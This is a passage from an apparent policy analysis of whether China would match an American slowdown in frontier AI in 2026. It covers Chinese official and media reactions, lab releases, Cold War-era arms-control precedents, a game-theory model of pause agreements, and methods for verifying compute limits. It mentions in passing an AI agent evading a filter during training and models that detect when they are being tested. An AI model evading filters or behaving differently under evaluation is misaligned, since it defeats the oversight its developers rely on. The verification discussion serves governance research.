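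Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes a harsher response to the Commerce Ministry. Relying on Global Times, she says the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But later in September the same ministry announced the first AI dialogue with Washington under the trade talks. According to The Straits Times, the two governments were already planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI when the essay came out. Beijing was evidently willing to discuss these risks with the American government even while denouncing an American company's plan to address them.

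Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, almost certainly wrote his article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the internet regulator, before he could have read Amodei's essay. Both came out on 12 September. Some reports nevertheless count Chen's article as another official reply. The Insider, relaying the Washington Post, says he directly linked the companies' initiative to American export controls.

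The article is still useful because it shows what one powerful official thought before anyone asked him about pacing. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the article's core message is that the party's political security comes before everything else. In the passages ChinaTalk translates, Chen accuses "certain countries" of invoking national security to keep technology from others through blacklists of foreign companies, export controls and closed software. An official who already saw American talk of AI security as a cover for chip controls was unlikely to welcome an essay asking for both safety and tighter controls.

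### What state media objected to

Global Times, a state-backed, nationalist-leaning tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In the Chinese text of the commentary, it also accepts that rapid progress in AI has created a danger of losing control, which it calls a problem for all humanity. It summarises Amodei's plan as choking China first to widen the gap, then offering conditional talks on slowing down together. It argues that shutting China out would make loss of control more likely, so slowing down on those terms would be pointless.

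Their summary is a little unfair to Amodei, who wrote that his steps need not come strictly in order. But he asked for the chip controls outright and attached conditions to the talks, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he was more committed to the controls. Anthropic had also published *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Days before the essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

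China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, was more suspicious of the American companies' motives but more open to talks. Its commentary, quoted at length in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, described the companies' appeal as a coordinated attempt to blunt China's progress, win friendlier policy at home and keep investors excited. The companies had coordinated far less than that. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, said on 15 September that the rest of the industry had hardly engaged with the substance of Amodei's ideas. But the China Daily writer also said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and suggested starting with the planned dialogue on AI safety.

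The main complaints were about chip controls, exclusion and bad faith. In the passages quoted abroad, neither newspaper argues that slowing frontier AI would be wrong if everyone did it on equal terms. That leaves open the possibility that China would accept a better offer, but it is also the easiest position for a country to take when it is behind and nobody has offered equal terms.

### Whether anyone in China agreed with the Americans

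Prominent people in China who publicly supported a slowdown are hard to find. Senior executives in the Chinese industry have generally not advocated one as a safety measure, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint. All three researchers Global Times consulted criticised Amodei. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times could choose experts who shared its view, so these three are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think in general.

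A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is more revealing. It went viral in September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model's calculations quickly, and he expects AI to match him at it within six months or a year. He doesn't welcome this. But he reasons that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies would still develop their models and end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and it applies to rival Chinese labs as much as to American ones.

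Liu doesn't trust the people proposing a slowdown, though he might otherwise seem likely to support one that bound everyone. He wrote that Anthropic having permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and that he stays at DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI to everyone. ChinaTalk found that comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and several well-known outlets, one of them state-owned, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

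The ChinaTalk writer thinks Chinese technologists, who know the American AI community better than almost anyone else in China, are coming to believe that the community is driven only by hostility to China. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, the writer told a Chinese attendee that Amodei sincerely believes democracies must stay ahead in a technology this powerful. The attendee could hardly believe the explanation was so simple. If many of his colleagues share that disbelief, even sincere American appeals to safety will persuade few of them.

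The lack of public support is weaker evidence than it looks, because agreeing with Amodei became riskier once the Foreign Ministry called his warnings fearmongering. Liu cut short a passage about communism in his own post, saying it might otherwise not get past the censors. A scientist who wanted a pause would have had at least as much reason to be careful. DeepSeek's founder and writers in the party journal *Qiushi* voiced concern about the danger itself in those months, but did not call for China to slow down.

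### What Chinese laboratories released

The laboratories' actions should provide the clearest evidence. Bloomberg reported DeepSeek's August release in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026), and TechNode reported Xiaomi's in *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). The list below leaves out smaller releases but includes fundraising and stated plans because they give some indication of future models.

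| Date in 2026 | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| August | Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training |
| 21 August | DeepSeek releases an experimental V4 Flash that handles more than text | OpenAI's largest planned run is on hold |
| By 13 September | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash | Amodei publishes his essay |
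| By 22 September | Xiaomi releases its MiMo-V2.6 models with open weights | OpenAI stops a training run after an agent evades a filter |
| September | Z.ai raises $5 billion, partly for its next base model | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models |
| October | DeepSeek raises nearly $16 billion | OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" | Amodei proposes legal speed limits |

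The only delay in the Chinese column is that of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai held back for a reason that would have applied whatever American companies were doing. The attack on Hugging Face may well have made Z.ai more careful, but that would be learning from a rival's accident rather than matching its restraint. The delay was also short, since by 22 September Xiaomi was comparing its new model with GLM-5.3 as an open-weight competitor.

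Nothing else on the list suggests a slowdown, but releases are a poor measure of one. A laboratory that releases a model in September has usually finished most of the training some time before. If a Chinese company had quietly cut its next training run in response to Amodei's essay, outsiders might not notice until 2027, when the loss of rented chips would be another possible explanation for the cut. Money and plans are earlier indicators, and both point towards more development.

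Chinese laboratories could also have copied a more specific American step. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. There is no sign that a Chinese laboratory followed. A Chinese company was unlikely to invite in an American organisation such as METR, but it could have asked a Chinese institute to do the same job. This is modest evidence against reciprocity between companies. It is better evidence than the release dates because the American step was public and easy to understand.

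### How much this tells us about reciprocity

Several American laboratories held something back in 2026, and none of the leading Chinese ones is known to have done so in response. The idea that Chinese laboratories would voluntarily slow down when an American one did now looks weak. Anyone whose plan depends on American companies setting an example should expect little from China in the first few months.

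Whether Beijing would match a serious offer from Washington is a separate question. Leicht pointed out that the American industry had not settled what "paced" development meant. It could mean a limit on what models can do, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes into new systems. Until someone chooses a definition, a Chinese official who wanted to reciprocate would not know what to match. Singer added that the science of verifying such promises was at a very early stage. Only the American government could have made an offer on the country's behalf, and it had said that it did not want to slow down.

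The best reply to these arguments is that Beijing could have welcomed the idea while committing itself to very little. Guo could have said that China shared the concern about losing control, objected to the chip controls, and suggested that the two governments discuss a mutual slowdown in their upcoming talks. That would have embarrassed Trump and put pressure on Amodei to show that he meant it. A government that privately hoped for mutual restraint had good reason to try this. Xi had another chance on 24 September, when he stood beside Trump, but he spoke only of human control.

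Welcoming the idea would have had some drawbacks for China. Guo would have been praising part of an essay that called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger. Xi was also due at the White House ten days later as the guest of a president who had just dismissed the slowdown, and publicly siding with Trump's critics could have soured a visit at which China wanted progress on trade. But Chinese diplomats are used to welcoming the spirit of a proposal while rejecting its terms, and China Daily came close to doing so that same week, so the objection still has some merit.

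How strongly the lack of a welcome counts as evidence depends on how likely a true reciprocator was to speak up. The observer in the earlier example began with a 30% chance that Beijing would match restraint it could verify. Suppose that, given the chip controls and Trump's position, 15% of reciprocators and 5% of non-reciprocators would have welcomed an essay like Amodei's. Out of 1,000 governments, 255 reciprocators and 665 non-reciprocators would have given no welcome, so the observer's estimate would fall to just under 28%. Someone who finds the free-welcome argument convincing might put the figures at 50% and 20%. The estimate would then fall to about 21%, a meaningful drop that still leaves the question open.

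The American proposal has since become more specific, but not much more attractive to Beijing. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed such a law, China would see a national limit for the first time, rather than pauses by a few companies. Amodei also praised the new incident channel with China. But he still wanted Washington to keep export controls in place while it sought coordination with Beijing, and he called a complete pause undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese officials who read the September essay as containment would find the same combination of export controls and proposed coordination in this one.

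## How China behaved under earlier agreements on dangerous technology

No Western government offered Beijing a limit on frontier AI in 2026, so that year's events can't show how China would treat one, but it has a longer record with other dangerous technologies. China stopped testing nuclear weapons almost four years after the United States did, but it has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal. It cut back commercial hacking for a while when Washington threatened sanctions, and it outlawed gene-edited babies after a scandal at home. The halt to nuclear testing comes closest to reciprocity, but a similar delay would be far too long in AI.

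### Nuclear testing

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France also paused, then carried out six final tests between September 1995 and January 1996. After that, China was the only country still testing (Gill and Medeiros, 2000, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*). Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions.

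China took advantage of its rivals' pause in nuclear testing. It held six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate, and at the test-ban talks in Geneva it insisted on the right to conduct "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros think this bargaining probably gave its weapons scientists more time. In June 1996 China gave up the demand and promised to stop after one more test, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China Detonates Nuclear Blast but Vows to Join Ban*. It carried out that test on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day. In September it signed the test-ban treaty immediately after the United States.

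The Independent reported at the time that China had earlier insisted on testing until a treaty took effect. The treaty has never taken effect, so that position would still leave China free to test, which means China gave up more in 1996 than it had to.

How much more is hard to say. Some weapons scientists told the leadership that China was "not technically ready" to stop. It had conducted 45 tests, compared with 1,032 by the United States. A physicist in the Chinese weapons complex concluded in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (Sun, 1997) that a ban would constrain China more than the other nuclear powers. But Beijing said when it announced the moratorium, in the *Statement of the Government of the People’s Republic of China* (1996), that it already had a "capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". It later claimed to have mastered small warheads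 by the 1980s. China could therefore stop testing and still keep a working deterrent.

China also made the decision under heavy outside pressure. Japan suspended its aid grants after the Chinese test of May 1995, and China's Central Asian neighbours protested about pollution from the test site. Gill and Medeiros report that the Foreign Ministry argued for signing to protect China's image as a responsible great power. The leaders sided with the ministry over the military, though out of national interest rather than a belief in shared security.

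Outsiders can verify a halt to large tests very well. Seismic stations around the world recorded the last large test, which was as powerful as about 10,000 tons of conventional explosive, according to IRIS. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* notes that more than 300 monitoring stations now operate worldwide. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. During the negotiations, China also tried to make inspections harder to approve by requiring the support of two-thirds of the 51-member executive council, or 34 votes instead of the 30 in the final text, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026).

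China says it has kept the moratorium for thirty years. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused it of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

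The treaty's monitoring body had detected two seismic events that day, both far too small to identify as a nuclear test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Testing “On An Equal Basis” or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026). Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, gives an estimate of about five tons, or one two-thousandth of the force of the 1996 test. China denies the charge. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) notes that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it by mid-February. A former American official finds the charge "highly credible" in the New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, partly because experts have long known that decoupling works. Washington may have unpublished intelligence. It also had a motive to make the charge, since it was pressing for a new arms treaty that would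 include China.

Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether China cheated on this tiny scale. China has almost certainly not held tests as large as those of the 1990s, because the monitoring network would have detected them.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Sha Zukang (2014), formerly China's chief negotiator, blames Washington in *US can untie the nuclear knot*. He recalls that the Americans pressed everyone else to stop testing, then failed to ratify the treaty themselves, and he concludes that they really wanted to lock in their superiority. He was also sure that China would ratify if the United States did. Xi's speeches on AI contain no such conditional promise, but Sha's came from a former official, and American ratification looked so unlikely that the promise carried no risk. His complaint is still fair. The US Senate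 rejected the treaty in 1999, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether an American promise on AI would outlast the president who made it.

### Nuclear arsenals

In the early 1980s China said it would consider joining arms talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their nuclear arsenals by half. By 1988 it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts, and in 2000 Gill and Medeiros thought it might also add conditions about the quality of weapons. The superpowers made very large cuts, but in 2019 Russia still had roughly 6,500 warheads and the United States 6,185, according to *Shaking the Rust Off the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Ratification Process* (2020). China had around 290 by outside estimates, and it refused to join the talks.

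China kept changing its condition for joining, which suggests it didn't want to join. But even after the cuts, each of the other two countries had more than twenty times as many warheads as China. A freeze at those numbers would have made China permanently inferior, and Salib expects China to reject that kind of deal in AI.

*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) reports a common American view that China sees no value in limits on its own military power. The test ban is evidence against this view because it was such a limit. China also kept a small nuclear force during the decades when the superpowers were cutting theirs, though it could have used that time to catch up. It then roughly doubled its arsenal, to around 600 warheads by 2025, while the American and Russian limits were still in force. American and Russian restraint seems neither to have held China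 back nor to have prompted its expansion.

American missile defence may have contributed to the expansion of China's arsenal. It threatens a small arsenal more than a large one, because few missiles might survive a first strike and defences could intercept those. In its 1996 statement Beijing asked all countries not to deploy such systems. Sun thought China's worries would ease only if the United States and Russia kept to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. A Chinese analyst can therefore describe the expansion as a reply to American conduct, although the delay of more than fifteen years between the withdrawal and the expansion suggests that other causes mattered too.

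Counting missiles from satellites is much easier than detecting a tiny underground blast, so detection was probably not the main obstacle. But China dislikes having its missiles counted. Gill and Medeiros write that its military treats secrecy as a form of deterrence and fears that openness would expose its weaknesses. China is short of advanced chips and might object to foreign inspectors in its data centres for the same reasons.

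According to Asia Times, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, a day before DiNanno's accusation. No treaty limiting those arsenals is now in force for China to join.

### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. The United States gave up very little, because it had long said it didn't spy for commercial gain. The agreement still allowed spying for national security. That suited Washington, whose operations Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. Global Times called American conduct hypocritical in an editorial the next year.

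American threats did more than American example to bring China to the 2015 cyber agreement. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019) describes the events that led to it. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of cyber thefts to a unit of the Chinese army. American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking. Shortly before Xi's state visit that September, newspapers reported that sanctions on Chinese companies might come within days. China sent a high-level delegation to Washington for four days of talks, and the agreement followed.

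The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, and the intrusions it recorded fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little to gain from reporting a decline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that a senior American justice official confirmed FireEye's findings.

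But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) credits several causes, including American pressure, public exposure, and Xi's drive to centralise military hacking and stop officers from using state resources for private profit. The timing fits the indictments of May 2014 better than the agreement. Some of the fall may also be an illusion, since more skilful hackers are harder to catch. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*, a sceptic said the sample was too small to show a trend.

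The improvement didn't last. Thirteen of the groups had kept breaking into companies in America, Europe and Japan after the agreement, though FireEye couldn't say how many worked for the state. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was conducting and supporting thefts from American companies' networks. By then the Trump administration was preparing tariffs over this and related complaints, so Beijing had less reason to comply with the agreement.

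Even so, the hacking agreement seems to have worked better than China's promises not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market. Morrison lists at least eight occasions between 2010 and 2016 when China made such a promise, and American officials said that the practice continued throughout. Nobody could measure compliance, because companies were afraid to complain in public and much of the pressure on them was unwritten, whereas a hacked company can at least examine its own computers.

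### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the world's first gene-edited babies. He had altered embryos, so the changes could pass to later generations (known as germline editing). Until then, China had relied mainly on administrative rules and ethical guidelines to regulate gene editing, according to Li in *The criminal law regulatory logic and future pathways of gene editing technology*.

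After worldwide condemnation, Beijing jailed He Jiankui and changed the law. The criminal code now bans implanting edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. China Daily lists tighter provisions in the Civil Code of 2020 and the science law of 2021. A July 2024 guideline went further, calling any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now, Caixin's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024) reports.

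China gave up little by imposing the ban. Laboratories can still edit embryos that nobody implants, and few countries offered a legal market for edited babies. Enforcement is harder to judge, because a discreet clinic could hide an edited pregnancy more easily than an army could hide a large nuclear test, and He Jiankui drew attention to his own work. Joy Zhang, who studies China's life science policies, writes in BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines* that there have been at least four national versions of the ban. This could mean that Beijing is serious, or that the earlier versions left gaps. She also notes that the national ethics committee lost its administrative role in 2023 and became a body of academic advisers.

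No other country had offered to hold back in return, so this was domestic restraint, not reciprocity. It is relevant to a separate question, whether Beijing can restrain its own researchers. It also supports Kendra Schaefer's view that a serious accident could change China's position on AI, because one scandal led China to pass a criminal ban within about two years.

### What the four cases have in common

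| Case | Could China afford the limit? | Could outsiders detect cheating? | Source of pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Probably, after its last tests | Yes, except for very small tests | Neighbours, an aid donor, other nuclear powers | Stopped in 1996, accused of cheating in 2026 |
| Nuclear arsenals | Not in Beijing's view | Largely | Mainly the United States | Refused |
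| Commercial hacking | At some cost | In part | Threat of American sanctions | Fell, then recovered |
| Gene-edited babies | Easily | Poorly | Worldwide criticism | Banned at home |

How much China would have had to give up best explains whether it accepted a limit. It refused the one that would have kept it far behind, and it accepted a test ban only after a last burst of tests. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons also fits this pattern, because it required China to give up almost nothing. Pressure better explains when China acted. It stopped testing when it was the only country still doing so, and it sent a delegation to negotiate over hacking when American sanctions looked close. The chance of detection seems to affect what China does after signing more than whether it signs, though the evidence for that is thin.

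Gill and Medeiros took a similar view of pressure. They found China much less willing to cooperate without an international consensus or a wish for good relations with Washington. But they were writing about a poorer country trying to recover its standing after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Suspending a Japanese grant would have little effect on Beijing today.

Four cases are too few to establish a firm rule, because three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways and four cases cover at most four of them. The selection is also biased in China's favor in one respect, because successful cheating leaves no record. Including other cases would change the conclusion. In 1988 China privately promised to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, and then helped Iran build its own version. In 1997 it promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and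 it cancelled a uranium plant that worried the Americans. Gill and Medeiros thought that promise had limited the nuclear trade and perhaps ended it. Adding these cases suggests that China may keep the letter of a narrow promise while working around its purpose.

### How far the cases apply to frontier AI

China is behind in AI, as it was in nuclear weapons, but it is harder to say how much AI capability would be enough for it. A nuclear deterrent can work even if the rival's arsenal is far larger, which is why China could stop at 45 nuclear tests. If Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and services, some level of capability might likewise satisfy it. If it comes to want AGI, a cap on capability will look more like the arsenal limits it refused.

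Private companies build China's frontier AI models, whereas the state ran its nuclear tests. China's hacking groups and arms exporters are therefore closer comparisons. The hacking groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and in the 1990s Beijing struggled even to inform thousands of small trading companies about its new arms export rules. A handful of AI laboratories should be much easier to control than either group. But AI is worth far more than stolen trade secrets. Of the limits covered here, only one cost Chinese companies money, and only that one lost its effect within three years.

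Frontier AI would also be the hardest of these activities to detect from outside, except perhaps for a secret pregnancy. A nuclear test shakes the ground and a hacker leaves traces on a victim's computers, but a training run in a Chinese data centre does neither. Washington took more than five years to make its accusation about June 2020 public, and outsiders still can't settle the dispute. China is only months behind in AI, so a violation that stayed hidden for five years would have decided which side led long before it was discovered.

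China's moratorium on nuclear testing is the most encouraging case, but its timing makes it a weak precedent for frontier AI. China began the moratorium 46 months after the last American test and used part of that time to improve its warheads. The United States could safely wait because it had a huge arsenal that would not become obsolete. After a complete Western halt in frontier AI, China could catch up in about a year or less.

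It also took more than American restraint to get China to stop testing nuclear weapons. By 1996 China was the only recognised nuclear power still testing, and most of the developing world wanted a ban. China faces no comparable pressure over AI, where the American government itself opposes slowing down.

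## What would make matching restraint worthwhile for Beijing

With so little outside pressure, Beijing would probably accept a limit on frontier AI only if it expected to do better under the limit than in a race. That depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is, how quickly it could catch the Americans cheating, and how much of its own work it would have to show them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines the danger and the speed of detection in one calculation but leaves out the loss of secrets.

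### How long a joint pause could hold

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research, but either could secretly keep improving its own. The roles are generic, though he wants to test proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

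Gan values a country's survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and assumes that each country gets half the control unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0. A country that advances secretly and isn't caught receives 3.2, and its rival receives 0.6.

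This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which returns both to the race value of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because 1.0 is better than the 0.6 the country would get by waiting. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average 2.5, the value of mutual restraint.

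Monitoring has to detect cheating before the follower catches up with the leader. A follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag, because it gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later would therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap is the same. Monitoring would then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more.

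| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost | Value of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The agreement breaks down at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Better monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Plan A's pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

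Even while the agreement holds, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of success. The 32% chance of failure is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might want much better odds that a rival's cheating would fail.

### Assumptions behind the date

Gan chose the values and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario that begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. The catch-up times worked out earlier for today's China ranged from 4 to 24 months.

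Beijing would probably first question how the model treats the leader. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret American advance, however many chips the Americans have added. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can fail at month 12.4. An American programme that broke the pause would start with a lead and far more chips, so a cautious Chinese planner would want to allow for a shorter response time.

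Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced AI first. If only the final result matters, such cheating by China would achieve little, and Washington could accept weaker monitoring than he calculates.

Both high and low estimates of the danger make an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's model, governments see less risk than the AI Futures Project does. At the project's figure, a 75% chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to do so is therefore not credible, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At 25%, the threat is credible, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost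 at once. Beijing's view may be closer to the lower figure, since Chinese policymakers seem to regard runaway AI as a distant problem. Evidence that changed their minds could help an agreement more than any concession on chips.

### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors must confirm both that declared computing does what its owner claims and that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres. Their proposals cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

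Declared data centres are the easiest to verify. Power meters can show whether the chips are doing more work than their owner has reported, and network devices can intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared task. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would add on-site inspectors. From outside a data centre, power use, heat and network traffic give only clues. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary spying are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work.

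Counting all the chips in a country is much harder than counting those in a declared building. Outsiders know China's total compute only to within a factor of ten, and smuggled chips may make up a third of it. An honest Chinese declaration would therefore include chips that American prosecutors are looking for. Unless Washington promised not to use the declaration against the people who supplied those chips, Beijing would have a good reason to leave the chips out.

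Inspectors must also distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split one large training run among several data centres that each look harmless. Slowing the connections between chips would hinder training while letting existing models serve customers, and a state would find this harder to fake than most other measures. But developers are getting better at training across distant sites, so inspectors may have to watch centres with only a few hundred chips.

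Evaluators inside laboratories could see more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares them to the resident inspectors whom regulators have kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Evaluators could also test models for improvements that the permitted work doesn't explain. Such tests can only justify further investigation, because some models can now detect when they are being tested, and a laboratory can hide a model altogether.

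Progress in algorithms is the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of those methods. Nobody could find every group of eight chips in China or America. A country could obey a ban on large training runs, spend the pause looking for better methods, and then resume training with a jump in capability that its rival did not expect.

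Inspectors would have some chance of detecting secret AI research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger cluster. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large training run on known chips, they could catch anyone using an unfamiliar method in those runs. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, few enough for interviews and rewards for informers to help. Those measures will become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a secret data centre would then need very few people.

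Inspectors would also need to visit suspicious sites quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

### What each side would have to open up

China would have to reveal where its chips are, including those it rents abroad, and let foreigners question its researchers. It would also have to protect citizens who reported a secret state project to an international body, which is hard to imagine under the present government. Inspectors would learn how well Huawei's chips work and which laboratories depend on American ones. American officials could use that information to design the next export controls.

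Jeannette Chu, formerly the export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, defended the AI talks in July 2026 as a way to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and perhaps how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good reason for Washington to talk, but a Chinese security official could cite the same argument as a reason to refuse inspectors.

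The United States would have to expose unreleased models and the methods of private companies. As the leader, it has more secrets worth stealing, and a leak would help China catch up. Trump has already refused, telling reporters after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up," and claiming a lead of at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Public measures suggest the lead is four to eight months, but a president who thinks he is at least a year ahead has little reason to show China anything.

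Automated inspection might ease the problem for both sides. Software could read a laboratory's code and report to inspectors only whether it found a breach. But each government would have to trust software that the other could have tampered with, and nobody has yet shown that such a system works against a determined state.

### What Chinese contacts asked for

Graylin came back from Shanghai in July 2026 with a list of what his Chinese contacts wanted from Washington. He and his colleagues rank the items by how often and how strongly people raised them. Removing companies from American sanctions and export-control lists came first. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off such lists, while Huawei has accepted that it will stay on them. The contacts also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and thought this would be easier to get than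 the best lithography machines. They offered to invest jointly in the United States and in poorer countries.

Several people, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. This would be the most useful option for a limit on AI that depended on safety tests.

These were requests from people in and around the industry, and Beijing has not adopted them as a negotiating position. The contacts also did not offer to slow frontier AI in return. When they raised mutual restraint, they were referring to how aggressively Chinese companies compete abroad.

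The contacts doubted that the United States would keep any agreement, and November's limits on remote access to chips gave them another reason for doubt. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blame the new rules on divisions within the Trump administration. If they are right, a promise from Trump may not bind his own departments, let alone his successor.

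A sceptic can reply that under each of these items Beijing would give up little and Washington a lot. Taking companies off the lists would give them real capabilities in exchange for goodwill. A shared standard could lend respectability to Chinese rules on what chatbots may say. Graylin agrees with the sceptics about China's motives but not about what follows from them. He thinks a deal is worth making if it improves on the present situation and gives each side something new to check.

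His test works better for the lists than for TSMC, because Washington can put a company back on a list in a week but can't recall chips that have already arrived. Supplying chips would also shorten any pause. In one of Gan's variants, where the follower has about twice as much research capacity of its own and relies less on the leader's ideas, the agreement fails at month 8.

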